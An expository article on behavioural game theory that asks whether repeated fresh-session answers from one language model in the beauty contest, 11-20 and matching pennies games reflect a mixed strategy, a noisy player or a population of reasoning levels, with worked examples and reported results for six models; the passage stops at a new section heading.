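# Repeated samples from one language model: one player or a population of players when reasoning depth is measured in games

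## How is depth of reasoning read from the choices of people and of language models?

Depth of reasoning is the number of steps a player takes in working out what the other players will do. A player who reacts to people who give the game no thought takes one step, a player who reacts to one-step players takes two, and so on. The measure comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games rather than how perfectly rational players would. Researchers can't observe the steps directly, so they infer them from choices in games where each further step leads to a different choice. In recent years they have given the same games to language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt.

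Experiments on people and on language models produce data that look alike. In a laboratory, 100 people might each make one choice. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 100 answers each, using an independent prompt for every answer, and likened this to an experiment with 100 subjects. A researcher can plot either set of 100 choices as a histogram and run the same estimation on it. But a model's histogram comes from one system that answered the same question 100 times. Its spread could come from one player randomising on purpose, one player making errors, or something that behaves like a population of players.

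### Two games that separate the steps

In game theory, a player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

The beauty contest takes its name from John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran it with numbers. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, all at the same time, and a fixed prize goes to whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average. With the usual fraction of two thirds, the steps go like this. People who choose at random average 50. The best response to them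 is two thirds of 50, or 33.3. The best response to players who choose 33.3 is 22.2, then come 14.8 and 9.9, and a player at level k chooses 50 × (2/3)^k. (Strictly, a player's own number also enters the average, which in a group of 16 lowers the first step to 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects worked this out.)

The sequence approaches 0, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If the highest number were above 0, the person who picked it could improve her chances by picking a lower one.

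None of Nagel's 67 subjects in the two-thirds game chose 0 in the first round. Their average choice was 36.7, and almost half of the choices fell in the two narrow bands she had drawn around the first and second steps, 30 to 37 and 20 to 25. The best choice against this group was about 25, so subjects who chose numbers near 22 did better than a player who followed game theory and chose 0 would have done. A level therefore measures how far a player iterates, and a player with a higher level can easily lose to one with a lower level. The level also depends on the starting point. A player who instead rules out numbers that cannot win, first everything above 66.7 and then everything above 44.4, passes through different numbers. Nagel tested 100 as a starting point and found that it fitted most of her subjects poorly.

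*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to leave less doubt about where the reasoning starts. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, the largest sure amount. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. Each step down gives up one certain shekel for a chance at the bonus.

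Here no pair of fixed requests forms an equilibrium, because the best response to 11 is to go back up to 20. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over requests. Every request a player uses in it must earn the same average of 20 shekels. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

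| Request | Level | Equilibrium (%) | 108 students (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0 | 13 |

The students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment clustered at 17 and 18, far from the equilibrium. Every request formally corresponds to some level, but the player may not have reasoned that way. When the students explained their choices afterwards, almost all who had chosen 17 to 19 described step-by-step undercutting, while those who had chosen 11 to 16 often said they had guessed. No one who requested 15 or less described five or more steps of reasoning.

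### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Both standard models of these data start from a level-0 player who ignores what others might do. Researchers usually assume that this player chooses at random in the beauty contest and asks for 20 in the 11-20 game. The models differ in what higher-level players believe about the others.

In the level-k model, a level-k player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1. The researcher estimates the share of players at each level separately, along with some allowance for error. Arad and Rubinstein's best-fitting version put 5% of the students at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3, with an error rate of 0.32. They point out that the error rate can represent either a separate type who picks at random or a mistake rate common to all the other types. So either about a third of the students were guessing, or every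 student had about a one-in-three chance of guessing. With one choice from each student, both accounts predict the same histogram of choices.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave players a more accurate picture of each other. In their cognitive hierarchy model a level-k player knows that the lower levels all exist and knows their relative numbers, but overlooks anyone at her own level or above. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution over whole numbers with a single parameter, tau, which is also the mean level:

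f(h) = e^(−tau) · tau^h / h!

A level-k player cuts this distribution off below her own level and rescales it, so that she expects a fraction

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

of the others to be at level h, for each h below k.

A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1. With tau = 1.5, f(1) is 1.5 times f(0), so she expects 1/2.5 = 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the beauty contest, she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. The same calculation for the next levels gives the right-hand column.

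| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, tau = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses run down towards 0. The cognitive hierarchy guesses settle near 22.3 however many steps a player takes, because deep thinkers know that shallow ones keep the average up. A guess of 22.2 thus marks a level-2 player in the first model, while in the second, at this tau, it lies slightly below what even the deepest thinker would choose. The 11-20 game has a similar problem. Arad and Rubinstein fitted a cognitive hierarchy to their students with a Poisson parameter of 2.36, and at that value level 3 and every level above it ask for 17. (The two models are close relatives all the same. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) puts them in one formula, with a parameter that discounts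 lower levels the further they lie below the player's own. At one extreme only the level directly below counts, which is level-k, and at the other there is no discount, which is the cognitive hierarchy.)

Tau is a popular summary of how deeply a group thinks because it reduces a histogram to one number. Camerer and colleagues found a median tau of 1.61 over 24 beauty contest data sets and suggested 1.5 as a default for new games. The values ranged from 0, for Pasadena City College students who played in pairs, to 4.9, for a group that played for higher stakes in a variant with its equilibrium at 72. A group of chief executives had a tau of 1.0, and game theorists had 3.7. Camerer and colleagues estimated the beauty contest values by matching the average guess alone, but the spread of guesses that the model then predicted tracked the real spread fairly well (a correlation of 0.72 across the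 data sets).

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten data sets of two-player games and estimated tau to be between 0.51 and 0.59 with 99% confidence, well below the default of 1.5. The human benchmark for language models can therefore vary by a factor of almost three, depending on the choice of games and fitting method.

### What the models were built to describe

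Economists wrote these models to capture differences between people. In Nagel's model, a person is strategic of degree n if she chooses the number n steps down from 50. Arad and Rubinstein describe the level-k model as one in which the population is "partitioned into types that differ in their depth of reasoning", where a type is a lasting disposition that a player brings to the game. *General Social Agents* (2025), which uses the 11-20 game in work on artificial agents, likewise describes the game as a way to measure how such types are distributed in human populations. For Camerer and colleagues, f(k) is the share of players who do k steps of thinking. They defend its Poisson shape by arguing that each further step puts more load on working memory, so fewer and fewer people go on to the next one.

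In Wright and Leyton-Brown's notation the assumption becomes visible as a weighted sum. The predicted probability of an action a is

Pr(a) = f(0) · π₀(a) + f(1) · π₁(a) + f(2) · π₂(a) + …

where π with a subscript k stands for the way a level-k player chooses. In the plain cognitive hierarchy every player above level 0 simply best responds, and picks at random only to break a tie. Nearly all the variety in the histogram then has to come from the weights, which is to say from the presence of different people.

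Human data give this assumption some independent support. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) used communication within teams to identify levels, and classified 11 of the 72 subjects as clearly level 0. The numbers these subjects suggested averaged 49.8, almost exactly the 50 that theorists had assumed for level-0 players.

Still, it is hard to assign a level to a particular person. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types in a number guessing game*, cite an earlier survey's warning that one observation reveals very little about the rule a subject was following. They had each subject play the beauty contest at six different fractions, without feedback, and checked whether the guesses rose with the fraction along the kind of curve any step-by-step reasoner would produce.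 About 25% of the players passed, which Hahn and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the share who reason this way. So although the guesses in a human histogram certainly come from many people, the histogram can have peaks at 33 and 22 even when most of those people are not reasoning step by step.

### How a language model produces a draw

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. For the text so far it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

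P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each answer sampled this way is a draw.

T is the temperature, which the researcher can usually set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at T = 1 a language model gives 33 a probability of 60%, 22 a probability of 30% and 50 a probability of 10%, each as a single token. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At T = 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, and as T approaches 0 nearly every draw is 33. The temperature changes how strongly sampling favours the top answer, but not the ranking of the three answers. The same language model and prompt can therefore produce a wider or narrower histogram at a different temperature. Kader and Lee used 0.5 as their baseline.

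Some language models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and then the final number depends on the trace as well as on the prompt. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the traces that could have come first:

P(answer) = Σ P(trace) · P(answer given trace)

Much of the randomness can enter early in a reasoning trace. In one sample, the model may assume that the other players will choose at random, after which an answer of 33 is nearly certain. In another, it may happen to add that the others will have reasoned the same way, and answer 22. The sum over traces has the same form as the weighted sum over levels above, with traces in place of people.

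Each draw in these experiments comes from a fresh session that contains nothing from earlier draws, and the language model's parameters stay fixed between sessions, so no draw can depend on an earlier one. As long as the researcher keeps the prompt, the model version and the temperature the same, the 100 answers are independent samples from a single probability distribution. In a human experiment, each person has her own distribution, and the researcher samples it once. Kader and Lee also ran a ten-round beauty contest in which the prompt included the history of the earlier rounds. The later answers in that contest did depend on the earlier rounds, much as Nagel's subjects adjusted their numbers after seeing each round's average on the blackboard.

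## What can a set of repeated answers from one model represent?

A hundred answers drawn in fresh sessions give a fair estimate of the distribution a language model samples from, and ten thousand give a very close one. At least three explanations of that distribution are possible. The language model could be one player who randomises on purpose (the mixed-strategy reading). It could be one player who compares the options and then chooses with some noise (the noisy-player reading). Or its sessions could behave like different people, each of whom reasons a certain number of steps (the population reading).

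### Three formulas for one histogram

Write p(a) for the probability that a draw is the answer a, and n(a) for the number of draws in which a came up.

On the mixed-strategy reading, p(a) is the player's strategy and none of the answers is a mistake. Researchers measure how well a proposed p(a) fits by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the observed draws:

log L = Σ n(a) · log p(a)

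Values closer to zero mean a better fit, and no p(a) fits better than the observed shares. So this reading fits any histogram unless it includes a reason for mixing. One such reason comes from game theory, where a player who cares only about her expected payoff randomises only among answers with the same expected payoff, because otherwise she would choose the best one.

On the noisy-player reading, the player has one belief about the opponent, works out the expected payoff U(a) of each answer, and chooses better answers more often. The usual formula is the logit quantal response:

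p(a) = exp(lambda · U(a)) / Σ_b exp(lambda · U(b))

In the 11-20 game, let q(b) be the probability that the player gives to the opponent asking for b. Then U(20) = 20, and for every other request U(a) = a + 20 · q(a + 1). With payoffs in shekels and lambda = 1, each extra shekel of expected payoff multiplies the odds of a request by 2.72. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that multiplying every payoff by a constant changes the formula's predictions, so a value of lambda means little without its units. (The formula has the same shape as the one for sampling tokens at a given temperature, but token scores are not payoffs, and whether the two kinds of noise match is a separate question.)

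The population reading uses the same weighted sum over levels as the cognitive hierarchy model, with s(k) as the share of draws that come from level k:

p(a) = Σ_k s(k) · p(a | k)

log L = Σ n(a) · log [ Σ_k s(k) · p(a | k) ]

In laboratory experiments, s(k) is the share of people who reason k steps, and for a language model it would be the share of sessions in which the model does so. The formula works for both, and it can also describe one person as a mixture of levels. Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023), in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, used data from a game that the same people played for 49 rounds, in which the lowest number that nobody else picks wins. For each player, they found the weights on level-0, level-1 and higher responses, adding up to 1, that best fit that player's choices. They then averaged these weights over players to describe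 the group.

The noisy-player and population readings also overlap. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer start from logit players who differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. In one version, each player underestimates how responsive the others are, and the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this version. A population of players who reason at different levels can thus be a population of players with different amounts of noise.

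Most experiments on language models assume that repeated answers represent a population of players. Kader and Lee leave the mixed equilibrium of the 11-20 game out of their analysis because they ask each "LLM subject" for a single action rather than a distribution over actions. But their 100 draws all come from one system, so together they estimate that system's distribution.

### Why single answers cannot separate the readings

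Suppose the population reading is correct, and a researcher somehow knows the share of every level and exactly how each level chooses. To predict the next draw, she multiplies each level's share by its chance of asking for 19 and adds the results, and then does the same for every other request. She ends up with an ordinary list of probabilities that add up to 1. Now imagine a single player with no level at all who uses that list as a mixed strategy. Each session contains one choice and the sessions are independent, so on both accounts the probability of N answers is

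p(a₁) · p(a₂) · … · p(a_N)

with the same p in each factor. The two accounts give the same probability to every data set that could come up. Collecting more draws doesn't help, and neither does a better statistical test.

In the 11-20 game the argument also works in the other direction. Since every request corresponds to some level, a researcher can rewrite any mixed strategy as a population by setting each level's share equal to the probability of its request. If a language model played the equilibrium perfectly, treating its answers as a population would give a mean level of 3.25. A researcher could not tell from the histogram that the model had solved for the equilibrium and randomised instead of counting steps.

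Answers in the beauty contest are harder to explain as coming from a population of level-k players. Level-k players who make no errors give only a few numbers, such as 33.3 and 22.2, so they can't account for an answer of 41. Researchers usually explain such answers by adding noise around each level's number, but the more noise they add, the fewer histograms the population reading rules out.

### A worked example

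Suppose a language model plays the 11-20 game in 100 fresh sessions. It asks for 20 in 20 of them, for 19 in 50 and for 18 in 30. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

If the answers represent a population, 20% of the players are at level 0, 50% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, with a mean level of 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1. If they represent one player with one level, that player is at level 1, since 19 is the most common request, and the other half of the answers are errors. The two estimates are close, but the population interpretation treats none of the answers as errors, while the one-player interpretation treats half of them as errors.

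How well a single player fits the histogram depends heavily on how she deviates. If she picked at random from the nine other requests, each should come up five or six times, but all 50 deviations were requests for 20 or 18. The log-likelihood is −179.2 for this model and −103.0 for the population, so the histogram is strong evidence against one player with random slips.

It isn't evidence against one player whose noise depends on payoffs. With lambda = 1, we can work backwards from the draws to the beliefs that would explain them. There are 2.5 times as many 19s as 20s, so 19 must look better than 20 by log 2.5 = 0.916 shekels. Asking for 19 gives up one certain shekel, so the chance of the 20-shekel bonus must be worth 1.916 shekels, and the player must think the opponent asks for 20 with probability 1.916 / 20 = 0.096. There are 1.5 times as many 18s as 20s, which requires an advantage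 of 0.405 shekels. Asking for 18 gives up two shekels, so the player must think the opponent asks for 19 with probability 2.405 / 20 = 0.120.

The remaining probability of 0.784 must go on opponent requests that don't make any further request attractive to the player. All of it can go on 11, because nobody can undercut 11 by asking for 10.

| Request | Draws | Expected payoff with these beliefs | exp(payoff − 20) | Predicted share (%) |
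| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 19.7 |
| 19 | 50 | 19 + 20 × 0.096 = 20.92 | 2.51 | 49.4 |
| 18 | 30 | 18 + 20 × 0.120 = 20.40 | 1.49 | 29.4 |
| 17 | 0 | 17 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 11 to 16 | 0 | 11 to 16 | 0.03 in total | 0.6 |

This account differs from the observed histogram only in predicting that about 1.5% of draws fall at 17 or below, where none were observed. Even if the account were exactly right, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no such draws in 100. Its log-likelihood is −104.5, close enough to the population's −103.0 that the draws give no real reason to prefer either.

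The draws don't determine lambda either. With lambda = 2 and beliefs of 0.073 and 0.110, the fit is slightly better still. As lambda increases, the beliefs that fit approach 0.05 and 0.10. At exactly those values, 20, 19 and 18 all have an expected payoff of 20 shekels, so the player is indifferent between them and the noisy player has become a player with a mixed strategy. The draws do provide evidence against low values of lambda. With lambda = 0.5, any beliefs that give 20, 19 and 18 their observed relative proportions also put about 10% or more of the draws at 17 or below, and none fell there.

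A more precise player can produce the histogram without the strange belief that an opponent will ask for 11 with a probability of 78%. With lambda = 10, these beliefs reproduce it just as well: 5.46% on 20, 10.2% on 19, 13% on 18, 17% on 17, 22% on 16, 27% on 15 and the rest on 14. They are close to the equilibrium probabilities.

### What happens when beliefs have to be correct?

The fit above depended on choosing the beliefs freely. Quantal response equilibrium removes that freedom. It combines noisy choice with the requirement that every player's belief about the others matches how they actually play. If the opponent is another copy of the same language model, the correct belief is the histogram itself: 20% on 20, 50% on 19 and 30% on 18. Against that opponent the requests pay

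- 20 for asking for 20
- 19 + 20 × 0.2 = 23 for asking for 19
- 18 + 20 × 0.5 = 28 for asking for 18
- 17 + 20 × 0.3 = 23 for asking for 17.

So the draws are not a best response to themselves, because a player who expected them would ask for 18 every time. Adding logit noise doesn't make the account fit. At any positive lambda, 18 should be more common than 19, and 17 should be exactly as common as 19. Lambda is 0.31 when estimated from the 19s and 20s, 0.05 from the 18s and 20s, and −0.10 from the 18s and 19s, and a negative lambda would mean the player prefers to earn less.

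It may seem that correct beliefs are all the noisy-player reading needs to become testable. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved otherwise. In their general version, a player sees each action's expected payoff plus a random error that averages zero, and takes whichever action looks best. They showed that if a researcher may choose the distribution of the errors, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any single game, with correct beliefs. (Strictly, every action needs some positive probability, but 100 draws can't distinguish zero from 0.1%.)

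Their construction can be shown with two actions, using the 18s and 19s from the example and leaving out the 20s. Asking for 18 pays 28 shekels and asking for 19 pays 23, yet 50 of these 80 draws, or 62.5%, are 19s. A player could produce this split if she saw the payoff of 18 correctly but misjudged that of 19, overestimating it by 6 shekels with probability 62.5% and underestimating it by 10 with probability 37.5%. Her errors average zero, since 0.625 × 6 = 0.375 × 10. But 19 appears to pay 29 in 62.5% of cases and 13 in the rest, while 18 always appears to pay 28, so she asks for 19 exactly 62.5% of the time. Haile and colleagues extend the construction to any number of actions. They also give another in which the errors for all actions follow the same distribution but are correlated with one another.

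A good fit to one game is therefore little evidence of whether a player is a noisy optimiser, unless the researcher restricted the errors beforehand. The logit formula restricts them by making them independent and identically distributed. In the example, that was enough to produce a contradiction, but it isn't always enough. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player in which logit equilibria allow almost any split between two of the actions, provided the Nash equilibrium action is the more common of the two. They suggest simulating what the model could produce in a given game before drawing conclusions from its fit.

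A model of one noisy player and a model of a mixed population can fit the same human data almost equally well. In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2016), 72 students played the ordinary game three times each. Logit quantal response equilibrium, which treats every student as the same noisy player, had a log-likelihood of −386.3 with one adjustable parameter. A level-k model, which divides the students into levels of reasoning with Poisson shares and adds random slips, had −386.8 with two.

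### What makes the readings testable?

One option is to fix the player's beliefs without using the histogram. Assuming that she has correct beliefs about a copy of herself is often wrong for a language model. Kader and Lee's instructions for the 11-20 game, for example, describe the opponent as a human decision maker, so the natural benchmark is how people play. Goeree and colleagues calculated expected payoffs against the students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment: 20 for asking for 20, 20.2 for 19, 20.4 for 18 and 23 for 17. A noisy player who knew this would ask for 17 more often than for 19. In the example she never does, so this version of the noisy-player reading fails too, although a noisy player with mistaken beliefs about people could still explain the answers.

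Researchers can also ask players directly what they expect others to do. Goeree and colleagues asked their subjects to guess how many of the 23 other people in the session would pick each amount. In the 216 reports from the 11-20 games, no subject put everyone on a single amount, and most spread the others over three to seven amounts. The level-k models, in which each player is certain about the others, predicted these reports worse than a uniform guess did. This counts against the beliefs that the level-k model literally assigns to players, though people could still differ in how many steps of reasoning they take.

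The population reading also needs restrictions, because it can fit any histogram in the 11-20 game if the share of players at each level is unrestricted. One possible restriction is that the shares follow a Poisson distribution, which never puts more than 37% of players at level 1. If each level makes a different request, a Poisson distribution can't produce the 50% of 19s in the example.

A second option is to change the game and see which account still predicts correctly. This only works if something stays the same from one game to the next. In one version of this assumption, which Haile and colleagues call invariance, the distribution of the errors doesn't change when the payoffs do. Under invariance, a noisy player can't choose an action less often when its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same. Haile and colleagues note that most studies instead estimate a new lambda for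 every treatment, which makes the test much weaker.

In the example, the predictions differ widely if the experimenter doubles the bonus to 40 shekels. Under the population reading, each level makes the same request as before, because 19 is still the best response to 20 and 18 is still the best response to 19. The noisy player with lambda = 1 and unchanged beliefs now expects 22.84 from asking for 19 and 22.80 from asking for 18, so she almost stops asking for 20. The player with a mixed strategy was indifferent between three requests, but if her beliefs are unchanged, those requests now pay an expected 20, 21 and 22, so she stops mixing.

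In another variation of the game, Goeree and colleagues placed the amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. The amounts run from 11 up to 20 in the ordinary game, but from 19 down to 11, followed by 20, in their extreme version. One step from 20 then leads to 11, and a second leads to 12. The table is based on the assumption that beliefs about the opponent stay attached to the positions of the boxes.

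| Reading | Same game again | Bonus of 40 | Extreme order of boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed strategy, indifferent between the three requests | 20% ask for 20, 50% for 19, 30% for 18 | all ask for 18 | all ask for 20 |
| Noisy player, lambda = 1 | 20% ask for 20, 49% for 19, 29% for 18 | 3% ask for 20, 49% for 19, 47% for 18 | 63% ask for 20, 23% for 19, 9% for 18 |
| Population of levels | 20% ask for 20, 50% for 19, 30% for 18 | 20% ask for 20, 50% for 19, 30% for 18 | 20% ask for 20, 50% for 11, 30% for 12 |

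The assumption about beliefs matters a lot here. If the noisy player's beliefs stayed attached to the amounts instead, she would expect the opponent to choose 11 with 78% probability. That belief had no effect in the first game, but in the extreme version, where the box to the left of 11 contains 12, it would lead her to ask for 12 nearly every time.

*Do Language Models Mix? (2026)* uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Many people find it odd that, in equilibrium, raising one player's prize for one of the outcomes leaves her own mix at half and half. Her mix stays the same because it depends only on her opponent's incentives. A noisy player with fixed beliefs would instead lean towards the option with the bigger prize.

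The human subjects of Goeree and colleagues behaved more like noisy players than like the plain level-k population when the boxes moved. Many of them asked for a high amount such as 19 even in the extreme version, where 19 is formally a level-9 choice. Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to the ordinary game, used it to predict five others, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0% is random choice and 100% is a perfect match to the observed frequencies. Quantal response equilibrium scored 79%. The level-k population scored only 17%, although it had fitted the ordinary game equally well, but it scored 60% when its errors also depended on payoffs. A model with both levels and noise, in which players expect noise from others too, scored 81%, which suggests that people's choices can reflect both.

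The remaining option is to collect several choices within one session, because a reasoning level that lasts for the session would make those choices depend on one another.

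## Do language models play mixed strategies?

The mixed-strategy reading requires a player who randomises. Researchers can test directly whether language models do this before looking for levels that last through a session, which is harder. Game theorists interpret mixed strategies in several ways, and what the test should look for depends on the interpretation.

### What a mixed strategy might be

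In the simplest interpretation of a mixed strategy, the player chooses to use a random device, such as a coin, and follows the result. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, call this the naive interpretation. People do sometimes randomise on purpose, as when poker players bluff or governments audit taxpayers at random. But a tax authority does it to influence taxpayers, so it wants them to know how often it audits, and it cares whether the rate is 1% or 10%. By contrast, a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions she uses, so her own payoffs give her no reason to stick to the equilibrium proportions.

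In the Nobel seminar *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi explained that almost any Nash equilibrium can be interpreted as one in which nobody randomises but everybody's payoffs fluctuate a little. Suppose a player in matching pennies slightly prefers heads on some days and tails on others. If the two options otherwise earn the same, this small preference gives her a reason to choose one of them each day. An opponent who can't see her preference still expects heads half the time. Economists call this purification. The mathematics is close to that of the noisy player, except that Harsanyi's player doesn't make mistakes.

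Osborne and Rubinstein object that people usually have reasons for their deliberate choices, and that it is hard to believe these choices depend on something irrelevant. The equilibrium would also be fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. They also say that anyone who uses this interpretation should name the hidden factors, which few people do. For a language model, obvious candidates include the order in which the prompt lists the options and a remark that happens to come up early in the reasoning trace.

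Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat the probabilities in a mixed strategy as other people's beliefs about what a player will do. The player herself may pick one action. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this makes the theory's predictions weak, because any action that is a best response to the equilibrium beliefs is consistent with the theory. A language model that answered "heads" in every draw would not contradict it, provided its opponent could not know this.

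John Nash gave another interpretation of mixed strategies in his 1950 doctoral thesis and didn't publish it anywhere else. He imagined a large population for each position in the game, with the players of each round picked at random from these populations. The probabilities are then the shares of each population that use each action, and no individual has to randomise. In the Nobel seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull described such a population as "formally identical" with a mixed strategy. For the same reason, a histogram of single answers can't show whether they came from one player who randomises or from many players.

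Nash also argued that the shares should match the equilibrium because players learn from experience which actions have the highest payoffs and use only those. They don't need to know the whole game or reason about it. A language model in fresh sessions can't gather experience, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### A game in which the player's own prize should not matter

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster tested whether six language models play mixed strategies. In his version of matching pennies, Row wants a match, and one of her prizes varies. The base prize is u dollars, and k is a multiplier of 2, 4 or 8. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's.

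| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects

- pu + (1 − p) · 2u = (2 − p)u from Left
- p · 2u + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u from Right.

Column is willing to mix only if these two expressions are equal, which requires p = 1/2. Neither expression contains k, so Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top is one half no matter how large her prize for playing it becomes.

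Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects

- q · ku + (1 − q)u from Top
- qu + (1 − q) · 2u from Bottom.

Row's two expected payoffs are equal when qk = 1, so Column plays Left with probability 1/k. At k = 8, Column plays Left one time in eight, which makes Top's large prize rare enough that both of Row's actions earn her 1.875u on average.

Three of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster used the others, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their makers' paid services. The prompt described a one-time decision against "another participant", with letters such as J and F standing for the actions. It listed the prizes but didn't tell the model to randomise or to maximise its earnings. Foster wrote 12 variants of each prompt, using three pairs of letters, both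 ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. He sampled every variant 40 times from each open-weight model and 10 times from each of the others, always in a fresh session. He repeated this at three base prizes, which made little systematic difference, so the shares below combine all three.

All six models produced a reasoning trace before the answers in this table.

| Player | Top as Row, k = 4 (%) | Top as Row, k = 8 (%) | Left as Column, k = 4 (%) | Left as Column, k = 8 (%) |
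| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As Row, every model favored the large prize. At k = 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of draws, and 96% of the human subjects in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt also chose Top. Gemini's choices may resemble the human ones because its training data evidently covered that experiment. At the $100 base prize, its reasoning summaries included Goeree's or Holt's name in 42% of Row draws at k = 4 and 27% at k = 8.

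The choices fit levels of reasoning better than they fit an equilibrium. A level-1 Row player who expects Left and Right to be equally likely earns an average of 4.5u from Top at k = 8 and 1.5u from Bottom, so she plays Top. A level-2 Column player expects Top and plays Right. Gemini's draws at k = 8 fit level 1 when it played Row and level 2 when it played Column, so a researcher who had seen only one role would have assigned it a level that depended on the role. The choices in the two roles don't form an equilibrium, because a Row player who knew that Column always played Right would choose Bottom.

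### How shares near one half can arise without mixing

At k = 2, all six models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 draws, Qwen in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and the other three in 348 to 355 of 360. Foster had listed Top first in half of the variants, so every model chose Top in 49% to 50% of its draws as Row, almost exactly as the equilibrium predicts. Almost any way of choosing would have produced shares near one half, because the k = 2 game is symmetrical and every prompt therefore appears twice among the 12 variants, once with a given letter standing for Top and once with it standing for Bottom.

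Foster also ran the open-weight models without a reasoning trace, and in those runs the letters used as labels affected the models' choices. At k = 4 and the $100 prize, Nemotron chose Top 53.8% of the time overall, but its share among the 12 variants ranged from 27.5%, when Top was W and came second, to 80%, when Top was Z and came first. Nemotron varied its answers to a single prompt, but in proportions that depended on the label.

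Counting draws separately for each prompt avoids this problem. Foster had 72 versions of the Row prompt, combining 12 variants, three base prizes and two multipliers (k = 4 and k = 8). With reasoning, Gemma chose Top in all 40 draws for 65 of them. A player who chose Top with probability one half on each draw would give 40 identical answers in about two of every trillion sets of 40 draws.

The Column draws of Gemma and Haiku are harder to interpret, because they varied within a prompt and their shares were not far from the equilibrium and differed little between variants. To see where the variation came from, Foster read a random sample of 68 answers with their reasoning, including 10 from Gemma as Column and 20 from Haiku as Column. In all 30, the model worked on the equilibrium mix, although Haiku got it wrong in two and left it unfinished in one. The model then argued for a single action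 each time. When it chose Right, it mostly argued that Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. When it chose Left, it noted that both actions earn Column the same and broke the tie by picking the one with the larger joint earnings. In one reasoning trace as Row, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

This looks more like Harsanyi's account than a coin flip. The frequency of Left depends on how often the model reaches the argument about joint earnings in its trace, and there is no reason for that to match 1/k. However, the sample is small, and Foster could read only the provider's summary of Haiku's reasoning.

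### Can a language model carry out a probability it is given?

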